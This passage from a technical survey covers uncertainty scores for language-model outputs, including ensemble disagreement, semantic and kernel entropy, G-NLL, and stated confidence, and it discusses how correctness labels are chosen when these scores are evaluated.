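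$$\frac{n-1}{n}\big(0.0052-0.0049\big)=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\,0.0003$$

Ten checkpoints gain 0.00027, and adding more can't raise the gain above 0.0003. Ten independent models with the same variance would gain about 0.0047.

When an uncertainty score uses checkpoints from one run, their expected disagreement is again the variance minus the covariance, or 0.0003. This is about a seventeenth of the disagreement between models from separate runs, though the ratio is rough because the published figures are rounded. Checkpoints could still rank inputs correctly if their disagreement rose and fell with the full variance, but sampling noise can easily obscure such a small quantity.

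### Ways to get an ensemble

Training each model on a new data set comes closest to what the theorem describes, which is an average over everything random in training. Gruber and Buettner could do this because they used InfiMNIST, a program that produces endless altered versions of handwritten digits. Each of their 20 training sets had 60,000 images. Most tasks have only one data set, and dividing it would give each model less training data.

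A deep ensemble trains every member on the same data and changes only the random starting weights, so it omits the variation that comes from training on different examples. In the digit experiments, however, the correlation between distributional variance and MMD², the squared distance between a model's distribution and the true one, did not weaken when a deep ensemble replaced models trained on separate datasets. The main obstacle is that each member needs a full training run. Saving the checkpoints and generated recordings for a modest speech synthesizer also took up to 400 GB. Checkpoints from one run avoid the extra training but are highly correlated.

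Bayesian methods start from a posterior, a probability distribution over the weights given the training data, and draw several sets of weights from it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this is impractical for models with billions of weights. Researchers instead train several low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model whose original weights stay fixed, or learn an approximate posterior over the adapter weights alone. This takes much less computation, but all members share the original model, so a falsehood learned in its original training is likely to remain in every one of them.

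An ensemble can also consist of existing models. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) used five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and needed only their generated text. They measured how much more similar answers were within each model than between models, which is close to the estimator above, and added this gap to an ordinary measure of spread within one model. On ten tasks with long answers, the sum ranked outputs better than the spread alone. The gap helped most when a model confidently repeated a wrong answer that the other models did not share.

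Disagreement within such a collection has a less definite meaning, because the models are not a random sample from one training procedure. If four models are good and one is poor, the poor model's errors raise the score even for questions that the model in use answers correctly. Models trained on similar text may also make the same errors.

### Disagreement token by token

An ensemble whose token probabilities are available can measure disagreement without an embedder. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, set out measures for this. Let $p_{i,t}$ be the probabilities that model $i$ assigns to the next token at position $t$, given the same preceding text, and let $\bar p_t$ be their average over the $n$ models. With $H$ for Shannon entropy,

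$$\underbrace{H(\bar p_t)}_{\text{total entropy}}=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_{i,t})}_{\text{expected entropy}}+\underbrace{I_t}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The mutual information $I_t$ is how much one would learn about the next token, on average, by finding out which model produced it. If one model is certain of "Paris" and another of "Lyon", the total entropy is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The expected entropy is 0, so all of the total is mutual information. If both models give each of these tokens a probability of 1/2, the total is again 0.69, but all of it is expected entropy. Averaging each measure over the tokens of an answer gives a score for that answer.

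Malinin and Gales tested ensembles of ten translation models and of six speech recognizers, trained from different random starts. Total uncertainty identified errors better than disagreement between the models alone, while disagreement helped to detect translation inputs unlike the training data. For example, if two models both split evenly between "Paris" and "Lyon", their disagreement, measured as mutual information, is zero, yet they are wrong half the time. A score meant to predict errors should usually include both disagreement and the uncertainty within each model.

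Token-level measures can count a difference in wording as a disagreement about the answer. If one model begins with "Paris" and another with "It's", their mutual information at the first token is high even though they agree on the answer. These measures also require the models to share a token vocabulary. The kernel estimator avoids both problems but requires many generated answers.

*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) shows how to test a token-level uncertainty measure on whole answers. The procedure samples one answer to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compares the final number with the solution. It combines the token values into one score and fits a logistic function that converts the score into a probability of error, so it can measure calibration as well as AUROC.

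### Varying the prompt instead of the weights

Many users have access to only one language model and cannot retrain it. They can still vary the prompt and treat each version as a member of an ensemble. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, prove that the arithmetic is the same whatever varies. For any concave measure of uncertainty $H$, and any variable $W$ such as the choice of model or prompt,

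$$H(P_Y)=\mathbb E_W\big[H(P_{Y\mid W})\big]+\text{disagreement}$$

where $P_Y$ is the distribution of outputs after pooling over $W$. Concavity guarantees that the disagreement is never negative. With Shannon entropy it is the mutual information, and with kernel entropy it is the distributional variance.

#### Paraphrases

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of a question while keeping its meaning. For example, "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" became "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They drew several answers to each wording, converted them to vectors and added up the variances of all coordinates. This total embedding variance equals the average variance within each wording plus the variance between the average vectors of different wordings. If all vectors have length 1, the total variance is also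 1 plus the kernel entropy of the pooled answers, with the inner product as the kernel.

The experiment used 1,000 questions from each of two data sets, and GPT-3.5 graded the answers. The table gives the AUROC of the total variance for GPT-3.5, with 12 answers per question in every row.

| Division of the 12 answers | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 for one wording | 0.835 | 0.692 |
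| 6 for each of 2 wordings | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| 4 for each of 3 wordings | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| 3 for each of 4 wordings | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 2 for each of 6 wordings | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Six answers to six different wordings of a question reached 0.849 on TriviaQA, slightly more than 12 answers to a single wording. Other scores also improved. The AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA rose from 0.801 with one wording to 0.831 with four. Paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy, unlike the tested changes in temperature.

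Separating the two parts of the spread made almost no difference to the ranking. On TriviaQA, with three answers to each of four wordings, AUROC was 0.869 for the spread within wordings, 0.870 for the spread between them and 0.874 for the total. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may depend less on wording. But paraphrases are worth trying for anyone who already draws several answers per question, because they take little extra work.

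Cox and colleagues also measured how sensitive a model is to wording by calculating the share of the total variance that lies between wordings. Even if wording had no effect on a model's answers, this share would be about one divided by the number of answers per wording, because averages of a few answers differ by chance. With two answers to each of six wordings, this baseline is 50%. The shares on TriviaQA were 52.8% for the base version of Llama 2 and 53.5% for the chat version, so most of the apparent sensitivity was sampling noise. With six answers to each of two wordings, the baseline is 16.7%, and the shares of 34.0% and 38.0% are much clearer evidence of sensitivity. The two-stage kernel estimator would avoid this problem because its expected value is zero when wording has no effect.

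Paraphrasing helped the chat version more than the base version. Using six wordings instead of one raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. The authors suspect that training on human feedback makes a model more sensitive to phrasing.

#### Clarifications

Walha and colleagues vary the question's meaning instead. Given "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", GPT-4o, a separate model, writes clarifications that ask which team or which player has won the most. The model under study answers each clarification ten times. The method computes the von Neumann entropy of all the answers together and of the answers to each clarification separately. Disagreement between clarifications is the entropy of all the answers minus the average entropy per clarification.

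If the model always names the Yankees for the team and Yogi Berra for the player, the spread within each clarification is zero and all the uncertainty is between clarifications. The spread between clarifications can therefore help detect ambiguous questions, while the total can help predict errors. The table shows AUROC for these two tasks. Input clarification ensembling (Hou et al., 2024) is a similar method that groups answers by meaning and uses Shannon entropy.

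| Task and data | Model | Spectral method | Input clarification ensembling | Kernel entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity, AmbigQA | Phi-4 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Ambiguity, AmbigQA | LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Ambiguity, AmbigInst | Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Ambiguity, AmbigInst | LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Errors, TriviaQA | Phi-4 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
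| Errors, TriviaQA | LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Errors, Natural Questions | Phi-4 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Errors, Natural Questions | LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The ambiguity results depend partly on how well GPT-4o detects ambiguity. If it classifies a question as needing no clarification, no disagreement can arise, and the score is zero whatever the model under study would answer.

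For the error tests, the authors asked GPT-4o for five paraphrases of each question, so the "clarifications" changed only the wording. The spectral method used 50 answers per question, while kernel entropy used ten. Some of the spectral method's advantage may come from the extra answers and some from the varied wording, which also helped in Cox and colleagues' experiments.

Walha and colleagues did equalize the number of answers for ambiguity detection with Phi-4 on AmbigQA. With 57 answers, the AUROC of kernel entropy rose from 0.48 to 0.56, still well below 0.69, and its time per question rose from 2.5 to 12.3 seconds. The spectral method took 31.9 seconds per question, and input clarification ensembling took 139.6.

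### Whether to call disagreement epistemic

Cox and colleagues call the spread between prompts epistemic and the spread within a prompt aleatoric. Walha and colleagues, following Hou and colleagues, swap the two names. Part of the conflict comes from differences in what the prompts vary. Paraphrases have the same correct answer, so disagreement between them is a fault of the model that better training could remove, which justifies the name epistemic. Clarifications can have different correct answers, in which case even a perfect model's answers would differ. This disagreement comes from the question, so aleatoric is a reasonable name as long as the clarifications are plausible readings of it.

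The spread of answers within a prompt can be epistemic or aleatoric. Alternating between "Paris" and "Lyon" reflects a lack of knowledge, but different answers to "Name a prime number below ten" may only reflect that the question has several correct answers. Varying the prompt does not distinguish these cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a different approach by Yadkori and colleagues, who use the mutual information of a model's responses as a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information is zero when the responses are independent draws from a fixed, correct distribution, so a question with several good answers doesn't raise it.

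Disagreement between separately trained models best fits the term "epistemic uncertainty", because it shows that the training procedure did not determine the answer. But zero disagreement doesn't mean the answer is correct, since all the models may have learned the same wrong answer, such as "Lyon". Similarly, a single model can give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of a question.

Total uncertainty usually predicts errors at least as well as either part, so the names of the parts matter more for deciding what to do about errors. If different clarifications of a question produce different answers, the system can ask the user what the question means. Asking the user won't help if the answers differ across paraphrases, but pooling answers over several wordings might.

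## Other uncertainty scores for generated text

Kernel entropy and ensemble spread can be computed from generated outputs alone. Scores for language models can also use the probability of each token or the confidence the model reports when prompted. Some of these scores need only one output, so they take far less compute.

To compute these scores for the capital of France example, suppose that the model can produce only the four answers, that each word is one token, and that the first word determines the rest of the answer. The first word is "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It's" with 0.25, "France's" with 0.1 and "Lyon" with 0.25. The three Paris answers have a total probability of 3/4, as in the earlier examples.

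### One output and its token probabilities

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an output $s$ with $T$ tokens adds up how surprising each token was:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(s)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t\mid s_{<t},x)=-\log p(s\mid x)$$

It is zero if the model was certain to produce the output and grows as the output becomes less probable. Perplexity divides this sum by the number of tokens and then undoes the logarithm:

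$$\mathrm{PPL}(s)=\exp\!\big(\mathrm{NLL}(s)/T\big)$$

| Answer | Probability | NLL | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 0.92 | 2.50 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| "France's capital Paris" | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.15 |
| "Lyon" | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.00 |

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, recommend the NLL of the greedy answer, which they call G-NLL. Greedy decoding picks "Paris" here, so G-NLL is 0.92. If the greedy answer is already the one shown to the user, G-NLL requires no extra generation.

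Their argument for it uses proper scores, the family of losses from which kernel entropy also comes. The zero-one score gives a loss of 0 if the observed output is the one that the model considers most likely, and 1 otherwise. If outputs really follow the model's distribution, the expected loss is

$$1-\max_s p(s\mid x)$$

which is 0.6 in the example. Taking $-\log \max_s p(s\mid x)$ instead keeps the same ranking and avoids numerical trouble with tiny probabilities. Finding the most likely of all possible outputs is infeasible, so Aichberger and colleagues let greedy decoding approximate it.

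The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper, because any prediction that ranks the right answer as most likely reaches the lowest expected loss. This suits the usual test, which grades one answer per question. The argument is weaker when many strings are correct. The most likely string has a probability of only 0.4, while the meaning "Paris" has 0.75. Applying the same derivation to meanings gives the maximum cluster probability, whose negative logarithm is 0.29. Estimating it takes several outputs, so it no longer saves computation.

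Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely output. Suppose a model starts with "It's" with probability 0.5 and then continues with "Paris" or "Lyon" with equal probability, while it answers "Paris" alone with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with "It's" and ends with an answer of probability 0.25. This seems to matter little in practice. On TriviaQA, Aichberger and colleagues found that beam search, which considers more candidate outputs, improved the score only slightly. The NLL of a randomly sampled output did much worse than G-NLL.

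Each additional token can only raise the NLL, so perplexity compensates for length by averaging over tokens. In the table, "France's capital Paris" has a lower perplexity than "Paris", although it is four times less probable, because its last two words were certain and lower the average NLL. In a long text, averaging can hide a single doubtful fact. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.1, perplexity is 1.03, compared with 1.01 if all 100 have a probability of 0.99.

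Using only the least likely token avoids this dilution:

$$U_{\min}(s)=\max_t\big(-\log p(s_t\mid s_{<t},x)\big)$$

The 100-token text with one doubtful token now scores 2.30, and the other scores 0.01. But the least likely token often reflects only a choice of style. "It's Paris" and "Lyon" both score 1.39, although "It's" doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. Some newer scores therefore weight tokens by their importance. Liang and colleagues describe two of these scores. TokenSAR weights each token by its relevance to the meaning. In CoT-UQ, a language model extracts keywords from written reasoning, and the score gives weight to the matching tokens.

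Written reasoning is another problem for all these scores. A model that has derived "Lyon" over several paragraphs will probably give the final word "Lyon" a probability near 1, even if a second attempt at the reasoning would have led to "Paris". Scoring the reasoning as well mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to phrase the derivation. Sampling the whole response several times avoids the problem but takes much more compute.

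### Several outputs and their probabilities

Predictive entropy is the average NLL over all the outputs that a model could produce. Malinin and Gales estimate it from $n$ sampled outputs:

$$H(S\mid x)=-\sum_s p(s\mid x)\log p(s\mid x)\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{NLL}(s_i)$$

For the question about the capital of France, the exact entropy is 1.29 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). The four sampled answers give an estimate of 1.50. The length-normalised version averages $\mathrm{NLL}(s_i)/T_i$ instead, which gives 0.94. Dividing by length causes the same dilution as in perplexity.

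Predictive entropy is hard to estimate from a few samples because one very improbable output can change the average a lot. Even in this small example, it takes about 60 samples to get within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence, but only six to include the most likely answer with the same confidence. Aichberger and colleagues prove general bounds consistent with this difference. They also simulated 2,000 artificial distributions over four-token outputs. Greedy decoding usually found an output with close to the highest probability, while estimates of predictive entropy still varied widely.

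A second weakness is that predictive entropy treats different wordings as different answers. We can split it into two parts:

$$\underbrace{1.29}_{\text{wording and meaning}}=\underbrace{0.56}_{\text{meaning}}+\underbrace{0.73}_{\text{wording, given the meaning}}$$

More than half of the total uncertainty comes from the choice among three ways of saying "Paris". In a case study, Liang and colleagues measured the uncertainty from wording separately and found that it correlated only weakly with correctness.

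Semantic entropy keeps only the part that concerns meaning. The procedure of Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group answers with the same meaning. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which is a classifier for pairs of texts, predicts whether one text entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers belong together if each entails the other.
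3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

If $C_1,\dots,C_M$ are the groups, the score is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{p(C_i\mid x)}{\sum_j p(C_j\mid x)}$$

where $p(C_i\mid x)$ adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in group $i$. The Paris group has a probability of 0.75 and the Lyon group 0.25, so semantic entropy is

$$-0.75\log 0.75-0.25\log 0.25\approx 0.56$$

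Without token probabilities, one can set $p_i$ to the share of answers in each group. Three of the four answers are in the "Paris" group, so the score is again 0.56. The two versions agree here because the samples happen to include every possible output.

With few samples, semantic entropy tends to come out too low because the samples miss some meanings. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 3/4, the frequency version averages 0.41 over repeated draws of four answers and 0.51 over draws of ten. Kernel entropy does not have this bias. Liang and colleagues cite a 2026 correction by McCabe and colleagues that estimates how many meanings the samples have missed.

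Grouping also ignores degrees of similarity. "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris", but "Paris" does not entail "Paris, on the Seine", so strict mutual entailment would put them in different groups. If the NLI model put "France's capital Paris" in a group of its own, semantic entropy would rise from 0.56 to 0.86 (or to 1.04 in the frequency version), even though the generated answers had not changed.

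### Several outputs as text alone

The frequency version of semantic entropy belongs here too, since it doesn't use the model's probabilities. An even simpler score is the number of groups, which is 2 for the four answers. This score ignores how often each meaning occurs, so twenty answers split 19 to 1 get the same score as twenty split 10 to 10. Semantic entropy is 0.20 for the first split and 0.69 for the second.

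Lexical similarity is the average ROUGE-L between pairs of answers, and its negative serves as an uncertainty score that requires no NLI model. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If this sequence has $c$ words and the texts have $a$ and $b$ words, ROUGE-L is $2c/(a+b)$. "Paris" and "It's Paris" get 2/3, the other two pairs of Paris answers get 1/2 and 2/5, and each pair with "Lyon" gets 0. The average over all six pairs is 0.26, so the uncertainty score is −0.26. If the model had written plain "Paris" three times, the score would have been −0.5.

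Lexical similarity can instead be too high when the answers are full sentences. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Lyon" share five of their six words, so their similarity is 0.83, higher than that of any pair of correct answers above.

Lin and colleagues propose a graded count of meanings, $U_{\mathrm{EigV}}$. Their method treats each of $m$ answers as a point in a graph and connects every pair with a weight between 0 and 1, usually the probability that one answer entails the other, averaged over both directions. Let $W$ be the matrix of these weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The score comes from the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ of the normalised graph Laplacian:

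$$L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2},\qquad U_{\mathrm{EigV}}=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_k)$$

The score often simplifies to $\sum_j 1/D_{jj}$, which holds when every answer has a weight of 1 with itself and no eigenvalue exceeds 1. With weights of 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, each of the three Paris answers has a row sum of 3 and adds 1/3, while "Lyon" adds 1, so the score is 2, the number of groups. With the earlier graded similarities, 0.9 between Paris answers and 0.3 between each of them and "Lyon", the score falls to 1.49 because "Lyon" now overlaps in meaning with the Paris answers.

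Lin and colleagues illustrate the score with ten answers to each of two trivia questions. Answers about which rock group Roger Waters belonged to had two or three meanings, and $U_{\mathrm{EigV}}$ was slightly above 2. Answers about what the singer Kathleen Ferrier died of varied much more, and the score was almost 6.

They found that the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of formula. Entailment worked better than the absence of contradiction, and one of their examples suggests why. Asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers such as "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Answers this poor rarely contradict or entail each other, so the uncertainty score was low when based on contradiction and high when based on entailment.

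Kernel entropy is also a text-only score, and it sometimes goes by another name. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes semantic embedding uncertainty, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of all pairs of sampled answers. This equals 1 plus kernel entropy with a cosine kernel, so the two scores rank questions identically. Wang and Zhang warn that similar answers may still differ in a crucial detail. Two sentences that give different years for the same battle may have almost the same embedding.

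All scores in this group depend on random sampling. At a temperature of zero, the model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, so its answers to all questions look equally certain.

### Kernel language entropy

Semantic entropy treats any two different meanings as equally far apart. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out that it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as from "house". Their score takes degrees of similarity into account. It is the von Neumann entropy of a positive semi-definite similarity matrix $K$ whose diagonal sums to 1:

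$$\mathrm{KLE}(x)=-\mathrm{Tr}(K\log K)=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. They are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the formula treats them like the probabilities of distinct meanings.

With exact matching by meaning, the four answers about France again score 0.56, equal to their semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any grouping of answers, some matrix gives a score equal to the semantic entropy. If a group has probability $p_i$ and contains $m_i$ answers, filling its block of the matrix with $p_i/m_i$ gives one eigenvalue equal to $p_i$. Semantic entropy is therefore the special case of this score in which answers are either equivalent or unrelated.

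With similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, kernel language entropy is 0.74. It is higher than 0.56 because the Paris answers no longer count as perfect copies. Four paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9 would still score 0.35. (The matrix includes the similarity of each answer to itself, which kernel entropy leaves out, so scores based on different numbers of answers are not comparable.)

NLI predictions do not automatically form a positive semi-definite matrix. Nikitin and colleagues therefore connect the answers in a graph with Laplacian $L=D-W$ and rescale its heat kernel, $e^{-tL}$, which describes how far heat spreads from one point of the graph to the others in time $t$. At $t=0$, all answers count as completely different, and the score for four answers is $\log 4$, or 1.39. If $t$ is very large and the graph links all the answers, even weakly, they all count as the same and the score falls to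 0. One can tune $t$ on questions with known answers, or choose a value for which the score does not collapse on artificial graphs.

The score takes little more computation than semantic entropy. Both require several generated answers and NLI predictions for pairs of those answers, and finding the eigenvalues of a small matrix takes almost no time.

Kernel entropy and kernel language entropy can rank questions differently. Suppose ten answers to one question split 5 to 5, and ten answers to another split 7, 1, 1 and 1. The table uses exact matching by meaning.

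| Split of ten answers | Kernel entropy | Kernel language entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 5 | −0.44 | 0.69 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | −0.47 | 0.94 |

Kernel entropy rates the even split as more uncertain. Kernel language entropy and semantic entropy, which are equal here, rate the case with three stray answers as more uncertain because they give those answers more weight. If the shares match the chances of being correct, the most common answer is wrong 50% of the time in the even split and 30% of the time in the other case, so kernel entropy ranks the two cases correctly for predicting errors in that answer. The two logarithmic scores may suit a user who wants to know how many alternatives remain open.

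### Asking the model

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, shows a model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The uncertainty score is

$$U_{\mathrm{P(True)}}(x,s)=1-p(\text{"True"}\mid x,s)$$

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.8 for "Paris" and 0.3 for "Lyon", their uncertainty scores are 0.2 and 0.7. Unlike semantic entropy and kernel entropy, P(True) can therefore be used to choose between answers to the same question. It takes one more short call per answer and requires the probability of a single token. Without token probabilities, one can sample many verdicts and count them, as Lin and colleagues note, but this takes much more compute.

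The obvious weakness of P(True) is that the model has to recognise its own mistakes. In Lin and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, P(True) was modestly better than random rejection for LLaMA and worse for the older OPT. Results for models this old are weak evidence about current ones, which are much better at checking answers.

Stated confidence can be obtained from the model's text alone. The user asks the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer, such as 78%, then subtracts the confidence from 1 to get an uncertainty score. This takes only one call, and the result already looks like a probability. But Liang and colleagues report that stated confidence is often too high. Wang and Zhang warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication and change with the wording of the prompt. If a model gives 95% for nearly every answer, most of the scores are also tied, so they can't be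 used to rank the answers.

Several methods try to make the model consider alternatives. One, which Wang and Zhang call TopK, prompts the model for several candidate answers with a confidence for each. Another prompts it for confidences that add up to 1 and includes "None of the above" as an option. In a third, DiNCo, if the total confidence in an answer and its alternatives exceeds 1, the confidence in the answer is divided by that total. If a model gives "Paris" a confidence of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.6, the confidence in "Paris" falls to 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. DiNCo then averages this value with a measure of how consistently the model gives the answer.

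BSDetector also combines the model's stated judgement with consistency. It gives a weight of 0.7 to the agreement between the answer and several samples, and 0.3 to the model's judgement of the answer, which is scored as 1 for correct, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for incorrect. If the agreement for "Paris" is 0.75 and the model judges it correct, the confidence is 0.825. Combining the signals can help when one of them fails, but the chosen weights may not suit another task.

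### Choosing a score

Access to the probabilities of generated tokens varies between providers and models, so it is the first thing to check. Aichberger and colleagues say that modern interfaces typically reveal them, while Wang and Zhang say that many commercial models hide them. Where they are available, G-NLL is a sensible first choice for short answers because it takes almost no extra computation. It did slightly better on average than semantic entropy with ten samples in the experiments of Aichberger and colleagues, so a score that needs more computation should have to beat it on the user's own data.

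Wang and Zhang offer the most direct recent guidance for cases where only a model's text output is available. They tested 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, using five samples for methods that required sampling. No method was best under all conditions, but methods that combine different signals or compare candidate answers did well under most. Averaging the model's stated confidence over several samples also worked well for open-ended questions. For multiple-choice questions, explicitly using the known list of options worked best.

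The software library *probly* (2026) offers two scores for language models: semantic entropy and the von Neumann entropy of a kernel over embedded answers. Their inclusion suggests that both are practical to run, but it isn't evidence that they rank errors better than the alternatives.

One score for a whole page can't show where an error is, so some methods score each sentence or claim in a long output. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence by the average probability that other sampled answers contradict it. If three samples support a sentence and one clearly contradicts it, the sentence scores 0.25. LUQ measures how strongly other samples entail each sentence, and a variant first breaks the text into individual facts. The number of comparisons grows with both the number of sentences and the number of samples, so checking 20 sentences against five samples takes 100 NLI predictions. Claim-conditioned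 probability can score each claim from a single output, but it requires token probabilities.

| Access | Affordable outputs | Short answers | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 1 | G-NLL | Claim-conditioned probability |
| Token probabilities | 5 to 10 | Semantic entropy, with G-NLL as the baseline | Semantic entropy for questions about each claim |
| Text only | 1 | Stated confidence for several candidates | Stated confidence for each claim |
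| Text only | 5 to 10 | Semantic entropy by frequency or kernel entropy, combined with stated confidence | SelfCheckGPT or LUQ |

Sampling can help even when compute is limited. Lin and colleagues found that three answers per question were enough to improve LLaMA's accuracy greatly on TriviaQA when uncertain answers were withheld. If only some questions can be sampled further, G-NLL or stated confidence can be used to pick out doubtful ones. This filter will miss questions that the model answers wrongly with high confidence, so it is worth sampling more answers to a few of the apparently easy questions too.

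## Choosing the loss and labelling each output

Testing any of these uncertainty scores requires a loss for each output, and the choice of loss can change which score looks best. For images and audio, Gruber and Buettner used the kernel score, which is continuous. For text, researchers usually label each answer right or wrong with a correctness function, which gives a binary loss.

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) counted the correctness functions used in 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Some of the papers used more than one.

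| Correctness function | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge model | 26 | 39% |
| Text overlap | 19 | 28% |
| Exact or near-exact match | 14 | 21% |
| Semantic similarity | 11 | 16% |
| Human labels | 6 | 9% |
| Unclear | 7 | 10% |

Automated labels appeared in 61 of the papers, and only 14 of those compared them with human judgments.

### Exact checks

For some tasks a program can decide whether an output is correct. It can compare the final number in an answer to a mathematics problem with the solution, or run unit tests on generated code. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) used a set of Python tasks and counted generated code as correct only if it passed every test. The same output always gets the same label, and its wording doesn't matter. The label can still be wrong, for example if the tests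 miss a bug or the checking program treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different numbers.

Exact checks also work for long outputs if the task has only one correct result. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) built six such tasks and tested more than 50 language models on them. One task is matrix multiplication, where their program labels each entry separately. If an entry should be 135, both 13 and −135 are wrong, but the other entries can still count as correct.

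Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every uncertainty score should pass a test on code or mathematics before anyone applies it to open-ended text. A score that fails where the labels are indisputable is hard to trust elsewhere. Passing is weaker evidence that a score will work elsewhere, because Ielanskyi and colleagues found that different scores did best on different kinds of task. A team that wants to screen answers about company policy therefore still needs labels for answers on that subject.

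Multiple-choice questions are another source of reliable labels. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) inserts each option into the prompt as if the model had written it, then computes a confidence for that option. The data set already marks the right option, so no correctness function is needed. However, the model might never have written some of these options itself. The method also can't test question-level scores such as kernel entropy, which are the same for every option of a question. If every question has the same number of options, the AUROC of such a score is exactly 0.5.

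### Text overlap

ROUGE-L, which the lexical similarity score uses to compare sampled answers, can also compare an answer with a reference. If the answer has $a$ words, the reference has $b$ and their longest shared sequence has $c$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{c}{a},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{c}{b},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L (F1)}=\frac{2c}{a+b}$$

The usual rule counts an answer as correct if its F1 value exceeds a threshold, often 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". The two share one word, so F1 is 2/7, or about 0.29, and the rule marks this correct answer wrong. "France's capital city is Paris", which is one word shorter, passes with 0.33. The wrong answer "Charles Darwin" also passes, with 0.5, when the reference is "Charles Dickens".

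With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words fails at a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, while correct answers of up to 18 words pass at 0.1. This may be why Ilia and Aziz found that, for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, ROUGE-L agreed well with human labels at 0.1 but only moderately at 0.3. Recall doesn't penalize length. If the reference is "Paris", recall is 1 for any answer that contains the word, including "Paris or Lyon".

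Gruber and Buettner used ROUGE-L for their text experiments and printed the loss as

$$L(\text{answer},\text{target})=\mathbf 1[\text{RougeL}(\text{answer},\text{target})>0.3]$$

This indicator is 1 for answers that count as correct, so the actual loss is 1 minus the indicator. Coding the formula as printed would turn an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. The rule comes from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, who reported that it matched human judgment for 89% of answers on CoQA and 96% on TriviaQA. These rates may not hold for newer chat models, which often answer in full sentences.

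There is no standard threshold. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists papers that used ROUGE-L with thresholds from 0.1 to 1. Papers even disagree about which threshold Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar used: Santilli and colleagues give 0.5, whereas Gruber and Buettner, and also Chen and colleagues, give 0.3. Liu and colleagues varied the threshold on a similarity measure for CoQA answers from LLaMA 2 13B. One uncertainty score, based on how far an answer lies from the centre of the others, could rank at the top or the bottom depending on the threshold.

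Software can also add errors. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used code for two other overlap measures returns zero when either text is too short, which means fewer than two words for ROUGE-2 and fewer than four for BLEU. Most references in the question sets they examined have only one or two words, so BLEU gives zero to nearly every answer, right or wrong.

### Embedding similarity

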